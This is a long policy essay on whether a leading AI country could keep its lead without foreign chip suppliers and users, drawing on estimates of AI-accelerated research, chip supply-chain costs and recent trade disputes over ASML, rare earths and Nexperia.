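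Estimates for three areas of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

That result is fragile. For two of the three areas, the data are also consistent with values at which progress slows down. And the estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more hardware. Chan and colleagues accept that the returns to research would be lower if computing power stood still, as it would for a leader without suppliers.

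Some steps also take time regardless of the researchers' skill, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more. Laboratories can partly avoid this delay by improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

### Whether research needs more chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a shortage of computing power could slow AI research: there could be too little to run experiments, to run the AIs that do the research, or to train the next model. A break with suppliers would freeze the total available for all three. The model of an intelligence explosion in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so its results can't show what a leader could do with a fixed stock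 of chips.

How much a shortage would hurt depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, usually written σ. It measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power and laboratories respond by using σ percent more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is σ. The usual formula for research effort is

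F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the computing power for research, L is labor and γ is the weight of computing power. The table shows what happens to research effort if labor grows while computing power stays the same, with equal weights for both.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 10 times the labor | Research effort with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
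| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

Research effort has a ceiling if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is above 1. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double research effort.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity with two models, using the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The basic model gives 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware possible. The other gives −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make an explosion very unlikely.

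The two models make different assumptions about experiments. The basic one assumes that an hour of computing is equally useful whatever the size of the best AI models. The other assumes that researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, so each experiment takes more computing as AI models grow. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Laboratories learn a lot from small experiments, but some ideas only help at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a much greater advantage over older designs in large models than in small ones.

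The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging to the second model because it makes the number of full-size experiments constant.

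Even if the second model is right, a leader that lost its suppliers would not have to run fewer experiments. The number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run depends on its research chips relative to the size of its largest models, so the number stays the same if neither grows. The laboratory could also run more experiments by taking chips away from its customers. For example, raising the share of its chips used for experiments from a fifth to three fifths would triple the number it could run, the same increase that 14 months of normal growth would have given it. But it could do this only once, and it would lose much of its income.

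### What AI already does for research

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then studied the company for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

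The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

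Doubling overall AI progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress comes from both software and more training hardware. If only software speeds up, it has to advance perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Research also depends on experiments, and if labor and experiments matter equally (an elasticity of 1), labor has to speed up by roughly the square of that factor. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that labor has to speed up about tenfold. Anthropic's staff estimate about twelvefold.

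Cotra's reasoning also gives a rough idea of how much progress a leader would lose if its supply of chips stopped. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every four and a half months, or 2.7 times a year. Hardware growth of 2.5-fold a year adds 1.3 doublings, for a total of 4. If AI has doubled the pace to 8 doublings a year and hardware still contributes 1.3, software must contribute 6.7. Without new chips, progress would therefore fall from 8 doublings a year to 6.7, which is about a sixth slower but still much faster than before AI began to speed up research.

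This is probably too optimistic, because a laboratory also needs more chips for its experiments. If its stock of chips stopped growing 2.5-fold a year, AI would have to make researchers another 2.5 times as fast each year to compensate. METR's finding doesn't show that this is possible. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but progress may still depend on compute continuing to grow. Nobody has yet observed a leading laboratory working for a year without new chips.

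The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, nevertheless moved its forecast dates much earlier after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given this less than a 4 percent chance by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers. They put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

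The forecast was published quickly, and its main new evidence concerns a single company. Its simplest extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, but a break with chip suppliers could slow it just as much.

If they are roughly right, though, a break in December 2026 would come too late to prevent the breakthrough. The leader would reach it about a year later, with most of its chips still working and several times as much computing power as China. This is the strongest argument for a frontier-first strategy, but it becomes much weaker if the breakthrough takes five years instead of one.

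The leader might also find it hard to keep the breakthrough to itself. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Both countries would then have much the same software, and the one with more chips could run more copies of it. The leader's installed chips would protect it for a while, but it would need new ones even more than before.

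### What self-sufficiency would cost

In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and the Boston Consulting Group published the best-known estimate of the cost of replacing foreign chip suppliers. They estimated that making every major region self-sufficient at then-current demand would take at least $1 trillion of additional investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. The American share of the investment would be roughly $350 billion to $420 billion.

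That was before the AI boom. In 2024 the same two organizations forecast that chipmakers would invest about $2.3 trillion in fabs worldwide by 2032, including about $640 billion, or 28 percent, in the United States. The forecast shows how much larger the industry has become, though it doesn't estimate what self-sufficiency would cost.

The United States can afford sums like these, which its largest technology companies now invest in a single year. TSMC and Micron have announced plans to invest $465 billion there, more than the American share of the 2021 estimate. Even if they carry out all these plans, the country will still depend on TSMC and ASML. Creating a second ASML would take much longer than building a factory, even with enough money.

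### China's attempt to build its own chain

China has been trying to replace foreign chip suppliers for more than a decade, so its experience is the best evidence of how long this takes. It set up a national chip fund in 2014. According to the Carnegie study, China had committed about $150 billion before a 2024 package added as much as $47.5 billion.

China's largest foundry, SMIC, has got further than many people expected. The Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, but SMIC still made 7 nm chips for a Huawei phone in 2023, using older machines and repeated exposures. TSMC had started mass production at 7 nm in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. By the end of 2025 SMIC had a somewhat better process, while TSMC was moving to 2 nm. The repeated exposures also raise SMIC's costs, especially for large AI processors.

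Memory is another weak point. CXMT was only aiming to mass-produce HBM3, the memory in Nvidia's H100, in 2026. SK Hynix began in 2022.

Some of China's apparent independence came from stocks of foreign parts. According to WireScreen, a company that sells supply-chain data, Huawei's AI chips have used TSMC processor dies that reached Huawei despite export controls. Huawei also reportedly stockpiled millions of HBM stacks from Samsung, some of which buyers had removed from cheap chips used only to bring the memory into China. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which American rules generally allow, as Epoch AI notes.

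A leader that feared a break with its suppliers could stockpile chips too, and do so legally. Memory and processor dies are small and keep for years. But in a shortage like the one in 2026, stockpiling would leave its laboratories with fewer chips to use.

Lithography has taken China the longest. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The team had used parts from older ASML machines and had trouble matching Zeiss's optics. The Chinese government wanted the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

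China would then have needed nine to eleven years from the Dutch refusal to its first EUV chips, and mass production would take longer. If the United States took as long after a break in December 2026, it would have its first chips from an all-American machine between 2035 and 2037.

The United States would start with important advantages, including Cymer's light sources, its other toolmakers and the EUV machines already in its fabs. But China has had more outside help than a country under a full embargo would get, because it has kept buying older lithography machines from ASML and other tools from the United States and Japan. A leader that lost all its suppliers at once would have to replace parts that China still imports.

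### Whether AI could rebuild the chain faster

China did most of this work without advanced AI, but a leader might have advanced AI to help. Davidson's claim that a break in trade would set a leader back only briefly depends on AI speeding up industry as well as research. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, describe how this could happen. At first, AI would direct human workers and make them much more productive. Robots would then take over physical work, including building more robots and factories. Each generation of robots and factories would build a larger one, so industrial growth could build on itself as software progress does in an intelligence explosion, though more slowly.

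AI already helps engineers design chips, and it could help them find the causes of defects or plan a fab's construction. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could also speed up robotics and so automate chip production. But they leave hardware out of their main argument because hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. They also accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if it had to wait for experiments and new supplies of specialized materials.

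A wafer spends about three months in a leading-edge fab, so engineers can complete only about four full rounds of trial and error a year. If a new process needs twelve rounds, it takes three years. AI that learned twice as much from each round could cut this to a year and a half. It could also test many variations at once, or stop some wafers after a few steps to get results sooner. But unless its simulations become much better than today's, it would still have to wait for a wafer to be finished to learn how it turned out.

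A leader without Zeiss would also have to build the machines that make and measure EUV mirrors before it could make the mirrors. Zeiss has to polish each mirror to a precision finer than the width of an atom and check the result with instruments that are themselves hard to build. Much of the necessary skill is learned through practice and isn't written down, which is why China recruited ASML engineers and TSMC brought experienced staff from Taiwan to Arizona. AI could learn some of this skill by watching and questioning experienced workers, but only those willing to work for the leader.

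The benefit of faster thinking therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking. If a project takes T₀ years today, a share p of that time is mental work, and AI does the mental work s times as fast, the new duration is

T = T₀ · (1 − p + p/s)

For a ten-year project and AI that thinks ten times as fast:

| Share of the time that is mental work | New duration | Duration if thinking took no time at all |
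|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.4 years | 6 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2 years |

Much smarter AI would help only a little beyond this, unless it also shortened the physical work. It might well do that, for example by choosing better experiments or coordinating construction around the clock. Nobody has good data on how much of the time goes to physical work in lithography or chipmaking. ASML took more than ten years to get from its first EUV prototypes to mass production, which suggests that physical trials took much of that time, although ASML also spent some of it waiting for suppliers and customers.

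A leader that broke with its allies would also have fewer factories to start from. In an article for Forethought, Davidson predicts that most manufacturing with advanced AI will take place outside the United States, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. He imagines workers in Germany following instructions from American AI to build robots with German machines. The next generation of robots would then also start out in Germany, so production would stay spread around the world. After a break, the allies would lose the leader's AI, and the leader would lose access to their factories. It would have to begin with its own industry, which accounts for roughly a sixth of the world's manufacturing.

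Suppose the leader's suppliers stop delivering in December 2026 and a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect. If rebuilding the full supply chain would otherwise take ten years, nine years of work remain when the AI arrives. With AI doing the mental work ten times as fast, the leader would finish in mid-2030 if 80 percent of the work is mental, and in late 2033 if only 40 percent is. If China produces 3 units of computing power in the first year and doubles its output every year after that, it catches up with the leader's old stock in the spring of 2031. In the faster case, the leader gets new chips shortly before China catches up. In the slower case, it has less computing power than China for more than two years and has to make up the difference with better software.

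## Whether suppliers could refuse, and whether they would

How long a leader could do without its suppliers matters only if one of them might refuse to deliver. By December 2026 no ally had openly cut the United States off from a critical AI input, but China, a rival, had restricted rare earth exports and won concessions. Allies such as the Netherlands and South Korea sell products that are at least as hard to replace, but refusing to sell them would harm these allies much more than the restrictions harmed China.

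### How a hub becomes a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that trade restrains governments less than many scholars expected. Those scholars reasoned that a country that hurts its trading partner usually hurts itself too. But global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can use it against everyone who depends on it. The government can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

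The government also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers. The United States and its allies could monitor the messaging network and cut countries out of it, as long as they agreed. The United States could gather information through the internet without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions that could shut other countries out.

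By these standards the Netherlands has a chokepoint. ASML is a hub, it is under Dutch law, and the Dutch government can stop a shipment by refusing an export license. South Korea and Taiwan also license exports of strategic technology. But the ability to refuse doesn't give a government a reason to. Roughly, it gains from refusing if

p · H > C

where H is the harm it wants to avoid, p is how much the refusal improves its chance of avoiding that harm, and C is what the refusal costs, including any retaliation.

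For ASML, C depends on how effective the refusal has to be. If the Dutch government stopped sales to the United States alone, ASML would lose 11 percent of its revenue, about €2 billion in half a year at 2026 rates, and American AI companies would barely be affected at first. To hurt those companies, the Dutch would also have to cut off their suppliers TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. That could cost ASML up to 78 percent of its revenue, or €14 billion in half a year, and it would harm Taiwan and South Korea, which have no dispute with the Netherlands.

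### What the leader can withhold

The United States has chokepoints of its own. Chip designers everywhere use American software, and fabs in Taiwan and South Korea use many machines from three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. American companies are also the main customers for AI chips and HBM.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can apply its export controls to a product made abroad, even one that never enters the country, if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. The rule's best-known target is Huawei, whose phone processors TSMC made in Taiwan with American machines. In 2020 the US government extended the rule to cover such processors, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. TSMC could have defied the rule, but it might then have lost the machines, parts and software it needs for all its other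 customers.

The United States has since used the rule against China's whole advanced chip industry. In December 2024, it expanded the rule again and also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The rule is much less useful against a supplier that refuses to sell to Americans, because it can only forbid sales. The United States can use it to keep ASML from selling to a Chinese fab, but not to make ASML sell to Intel. To force a sale, the United States would have to threaten some other punishment, and most economic punishments would backfire. If SK Hynix withheld memory and the United States responded by stopping Lam Research from servicing its machines, SK Hynix would soon make less memory for all its customers.

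Tariffs and security guarantees don't have this drawback, because an American president could threaten to impose tariffs or withdraw military support without touching the chip supply chain. Washington has already used the threat of tariffs to get TSMC to build more in Arizona. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States, and the Netherlands and Germany rely on NATO.

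### Leicht's case for middle powers

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, looks at the same bargain from the perspective of "middle powers", rich countries with no frontier models of their own. He expects that, by default, they will suffer most of the disruption from AI and receive little of the benefit. American companies can use their best models to build better ones, so the gap would grow until a European government could no longer resist an American demand for territory or a military base.

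Leicht thinks these countries should hold on to whatever stays scarce when intelligence is abundant. This includes upstream goods and skills such as lithography machines, chipmaking and HBM, which become more valuable as AI does. It also includes the downstream physical work of turning AI designs into products. If an AI designs a cancer drug, somebody still has to run the trials and build the factory, and Germany, Japan and South Korea are good at this kind of work. He wants governments to block foreign takeovers of companies with these skills, because a robotics factory that sells for a few billion dollars today could be worth far more later.

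He also proposes that middle powers build data centers for American AI companies in return for a promise of equal access to their models. He prefers deals with the companies to deals with the US government, because companies with money at stake would lobby against a cutoff.

Leicht seriously doubts how well this would work. The United States would still have more leverage overall, and a reason to rebuild the missing industries at home and drop its partners. It could also retaliate in unrelated areas, for example by sharing less intelligence about Ukraine. The surest protection would be for the middle powers to build a frontier model together, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years. But they would need some 3 million Blackwell-class chips from Nvidia, about an eighth of the computing power the world is on track to add in 2027. To get the chips, they would probably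 have to threaten to withhold Dutch machines or Korean memory. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

His upstream and downstream advantages would matter at different times. A leader most needs chipmaking machines and memory while it is developing transformative AI, and most needs factories and trials after that. A bigger difficulty is that each chokepoint belongs to one country. If the Netherlands withheld machines on behalf of all middle powers, it would suffer most of the losses and receive a small part of the benefit. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy weakens its bargaining power.

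### What happened when governments used their leverage

| Case | Who pressed whom | Relation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools, since 2019 | United States on the Netherlands and Japan | Allies | Both limited sales to China but kept servicing machines there |
| Chip chemicals, 2019 | Japan on South Korea | Both US allies | South Korea found other sources |
| Electricity, March 2025 | Ontario on the United States | Allies | Ontario backed down after a day |
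| Rare earths, 2025 | China on the United States | Rivals | United States suspended an export rule and cut a tariff |
| Nexperia, 2025 | China on the Netherlands | Rivals | Dutch government suspended its order |
| ASML, January 2026 | Europeans on the United States | Allies | Only talk |

### Dutch and Japanese export controls

In 2019, after months of American lobbying, the Dutch government decided to keep an EUV machine from China. In October 2022 the United States went much further and barred its own companies from selling many advanced chipmaking tools to China. Its allies had not yet agreed to do the same, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could have taken some of the lost orders.

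In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the US export controls, although CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials called it an "understanding" rather than a deal. That year Japan restricted 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands restricted its more advanced DUV machines. Both governments knew that the United States could otherwise try to impose the limits through its foreign direct product rule. When the United States expanded that rule in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had their own controls.

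The Netherlands and Japan have not stopped their companies from servicing machines already in China. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would close this gap whether or not the allies agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the US government would have 60 days to list the machines and fabs the bill covers. By day 150, it would have to certify that the allies have matched American controls or apply the foreign direct product rule to them. The bill covers every facility run by five Chinese companies, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, according to Senator Ricketts's office (2026). ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales,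 IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports.

Some experts think the foreign machines in Chinese fabs would stop working within a year if suppliers no longer serviced them. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers who maintain them in China are Chinese and could change employers, and Chinese companies could supply some of the parts. Lithography machines would be the hardest to keep running.

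The Dutch foreign ministry called measures of this kind "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Allies have defied such an order before. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan gave up within months. ChinaTalk points out that the Europeans then considered the pipeline vital to their energy security, whereas only the profits of a few companies are at stake today. It also argues that allies who put up with threats to annex Greenland won't break with Washington over an export rule.

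That is probably true of an open break. But the Netherlands and Japan could comply on paper and enforce the rules halfheartedly, which Washington would find hard to punish. They may not face the choice soon, since IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported in early December that the bill might be delayed until the following year.

### China's rare earth controls

Rare earths are a group of metals whose uses include the strong magnets in chipmaking machines, hard drives and robots. China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

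In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It issued them slowly, and in May Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets. The United States responded by stopping sales of goods China relied on: chip design software, some jet engine parts and ethane, a gas that Chinese chemical plants use. By early July the two governments had agreed to resume deliveries in both directions.

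The United States and China imposed further trade restrictions that autumn. In late September the United States extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. On October 9 China announced controls on five more rare earths and a rule, modeled on American ones, that certain foreign-made goods would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. A Dutch lithography machine being shipped to Arizona could have needed such a license. China would review exports for advanced chips case by case.

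Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and controls on critical software. On October 30 he and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the licenses it had introduced in April. The United States suspended its subsidiary rule for a year and cut one of its tariffs from 20 to 10 percent.

American officials had long said that export controls were a matter of national security and not open to negotiation, but China got them to suspend one within five weeks. It could do so because p was high, since American factories had no other source, and C was moderate. C was moderate because the two countries were already in a trade war, which left China little goodwill to lose, and because no American troops protect China.

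The threat also made future threats less effective. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare earth mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for its products for ten years. Any ally that withheld a product from the United States could expect the same reaction, though it would have less to fear if the product took a decade to replace. In the meantime the dependence is mutual, because China needs Nvidia's chips and Nvidia needs Chinese minerals to make them (CFR, *AI's Economic Winners*, 2026).

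### The seizure of Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, many of which sell for a few cents and go into cars. Its owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company on the American blacklist, so the subsidiary rule of September 2025 would have covered Nexperia too. Dutch court documents show that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption.

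On September 30, the day after the American rule came out, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia. The government said it feared the chief executive was moving technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court suspended him a week later.

China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers need months to test and approve a replacement. Within weeks, Honda had to stop production in Mexico. China began to allow exports again after the truce between Trump and Xi, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. The court did not reinstate the chief executive, and the company's European and Chinese halves remained in dispute.

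The Dutch government denied that it had acted at Washington's request. But its action was in line with American policy, and China retaliated. The crisis eased only when Washington and Beijing settled a wider dispute. Every new control that the United States asks of its allies carries a similar risk, and China can make refusing look like the less damaging choice.

### Talk of withholding ASML's machines

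In January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, to press Denmark into selling Greenland. European governments discussed imposing tariffs on €93 billion of American goods and using the anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law that lets the EU restrict exports, among other things. Some commentators suggested that Europe withhold ASML's machines.

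Trump dropped the tariffs four days after announcing them. ASML kept shipping its machines throughout, and no government formally proposed stopping the shipments. It is hard to say whether the idea influenced Trump, because American share and bond prices had also fallen and NATO's secretary general had offered him a way to back down.

Ontario did act on such a threat. On March 10, 2025, during an earlier tariff dispute, the Canadian province put a 25 percent surcharge on the electricity it sells to Michigan, Minnesota and New York, and its premier, Doug Ford, talked of cutting off the supply. The next day Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminum. Ford suspended the surcharge in return for a meeting. Leicht expects the United States to respond to pressure in this way, by retaliating where the other side is weaker.

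American allies have been tougher on each other. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labor. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running, and South Korea found other suppliers and made more of the chemicals itself. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. So a democracy may well restrict a chip input to put pressure on a friendly country, at least if that country can't retaliate strongly.

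### Selling to China instead

An ally could put pressure on Washington by selling more to China instead of cutting off the United States. The extra sales would earn the ally money, so C in the formula above could be negative, at least before any American retaliation.

The American lead over China depends partly on allies' willingness to give up sales to China. If TSMC switched to Chinese customers, China could overtake the United States in computing power within a year or two. Chipmaking machines would be easier to sell but would take longer to have an effect. About eight EUV machines would be enough for a Chinese fab the size of TSMC's first one in Arizona, but SMIC would need years to learn to use them well, and China would still be short of HBM.

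A leader that alienates its allies could therefore lose its advantage as its own supply shrinks and its rival's grows. The United States is better protected against the growth of its rival's supply, because it can block allies' sales to China with the foreign direct product rule or by withholding light sources from ASML. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea also have their own reasons not to strengthen China's military. CSIS notes that Taiwan publicly supported the American rule in 2022.

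So a supplier is unlikely to start selling EUV machines to China out of anger about a tariff. It is more likely to refuse the next American request, such as a ban on servicing, or to let existing controls lapse as technology advances. The Trump administration has also weakened the American case by considering looser controls of its own and going back and forth on sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China. A Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers that Nvidia wants to keep.

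The two kinds of dependence create conflicting pressures on American policy. Washington has to demand sacrifices from ASML and Tokyo Electron to keep its lead over China, but it also has to keep its own supply secure by staying on good terms with the governments that could stop those companies from delivering.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the Trump administration's attempt to organize these relationships. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of it, says America's opponents use dependency "as a leash", according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*.

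Seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Netherlands joined in June despite the dispute over the MATCH Act (Martindale, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU at about the same time.

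The declaration calls for members to cooperate against unfair trade practices and protect sensitive technology. But Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as non-binding, so it doesn't oblige South Korea to keep selling memory to the United States in a crisis, or the United States to keep selling chips to South Korea.

On November 15, 2026, ten countries signed another agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. The signers were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They include South Korea, the main source of HBM, but not the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

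Public records show little spending by the initiative. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, about a thousandth of what TSMC plans to invest in Arizona. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much Congress had approved or the department had paid out. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. It would combine shipping and customs records to flag suspicious shipments, which could help catch smuggled chips. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the system would give Washington more of a panopticon than a chokepoint.

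Bean considers Pax Silica the best available forum of its kind but finds few tangible results (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). One common criticism he lists is that it leaves out Canada, which has good data center sites, and Mexico, which has server factories. In the Philippines, a planned technology hub has drawn tens of thousands of protesters (Maxwell 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

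In August a leaked State Department letter warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*. The warning may keep a few governments out of Chinese projects. It also gives countries that trade heavily with China, such as South Korea, more to lose from membership in Pax Silica, which has not yet given them much in return.

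### If allies came to fear the lead

Taiwan's one-generation rule for overseas chip factories is probably the closest an ally has come to withholding an AI input. The rule limits where companies can make the newest chips, but not who can buy them.

This record is reassuring about disputes like those of the past few years. It is weaker evidence about a leader on the verge of transformative AI, because no ally has yet had to fear one. In a tariff dispute, H, the harm a refusal could prevent, is perhaps 1 percent of national income. A refusal that would cost 5 percent of a year's income and had a one in ten chance of working would be worthwhile only if H were at least half a year's income. Tariffs do far less harm than that, but a permanent loss of independence might well do more. Allies experienced this kind of dependence on a small scale in June 2026, when Washington cut off foreign access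 to Claude Fable 5.

Suppliers with such fears would have reason to refuse early, before the leader stopped needing them. But an ally that stopped the United States might hand the lead to China, which most allies fear more. An ally might also notice the danger too late, because leading companies keep much of their progress secret. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, a government that became alarmed in the middle of that year would have only months to act.

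Only a cutoff of chips or memory could stop a leader quickly, and these come from Taiwan and South Korea, the suppliers that most need American protection. The Netherlands is in less danger of attack, so it could refuse more easily, but its refusal would have a quick effect only if it stopped ASML from servicing the machines that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix already use.

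## Whether a lead pays off without foreign users

Even if every supplier keeps delivering, a leading country may gain little from its lead unless people in other countries use its AI. Foreign customers help pay for the next models. Foreign factories and workers can turn what AI designs into goods. And foreign governments are more likely to accept American leadership if their countries share in the benefits. In June 2026 the United States briefly cut foreigners off from its most capable models, and their response gives some idea of how they might react to a longer cutoff.

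### Paying for the next models

Alphabet and Microsoft each get about half of their revenue from outside the United States, according to their annual reports. Their combined foreign revenue is more than $300 billion a year, while the five biggest American technology companies planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026. Most of the foreign revenue comes from advertising and ordinary software, so Alphabet and Microsoft would lose it only if other countries turned against American technology in general.

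The foreign share of revenue is harder to estimate for the AI labs. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of its Claude models came from abroad. But it earns most of its money from businesses, and the American share of that revenue is probably larger than the American share of consumer use. By mid-2026 its revenue was nearly $47 billion a year, according to DW. If half of this came from abroad, losing every foreign customer would cost Anthropic about $23 billion a year.

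That is less than the $30 billion it raised from investors in February 2026, so it could probably get through a bad year. It could also use the chips that had served foreign users for its own research or for American customers. The larger danger is that investors, who recently valued the company at almost a trillion dollars, would value it much lower if it could sell only to Americans.

The need for foreign revenue would probably shrink after transformative AI. American employers spend about $15 trillion a year on wages and benefits. If AI companies earned 5 percent of that by doing some of the work, they would take in $750 billion a year without any foreign customers. Competition might keep their prices lower, and employers would need time to reorganize. Still, foreign revenue matters most in the years before transformative AI, when the companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers.

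### German factories and American AI

The leading country would probably need foreign factories most just after the breakthrough. Davidson's example of American AI directing German factories, from his Forethought article, is based on the idea that cheap mental work makes machines, materials and workers more valuable.

Who would profit depends on competition. Davidson thinks that a single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but that if several competed, the German manufacturers might keep most of them. Suppose a factory earns €100 million a year and the best American AI would raise that to €300 million. A monopolist could charge almost €200 million a year for it. But if a free Chinese model would raise earnings to €250 million, the owner would pay at most €50 million for the American one. A leader's income from foreign factories therefore depends heavily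 on how far behind the next-best model is.

The American government could forbid its companies to sell AI to foreign factories. Davidson expects this to reduce the companies' revenue massively and drive some customers to Chinese companies. He also asks whether American companies could buy foreign factories. That would work only if other governments allowed it, and Leicht wants them to block such takeovers.

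A leader could eventually build enough factories of its own. The United States has about a sixth of the world's manufacturing, so it would need to grow fivefold to match everyone else's present output. This would take 54 years at 3 percent annual growth, but a little over two years if robots allowed American industry to double every year. A leader with transformative AI would therefore still need foreign factories, but perhaps only for a few years.

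### Political consent

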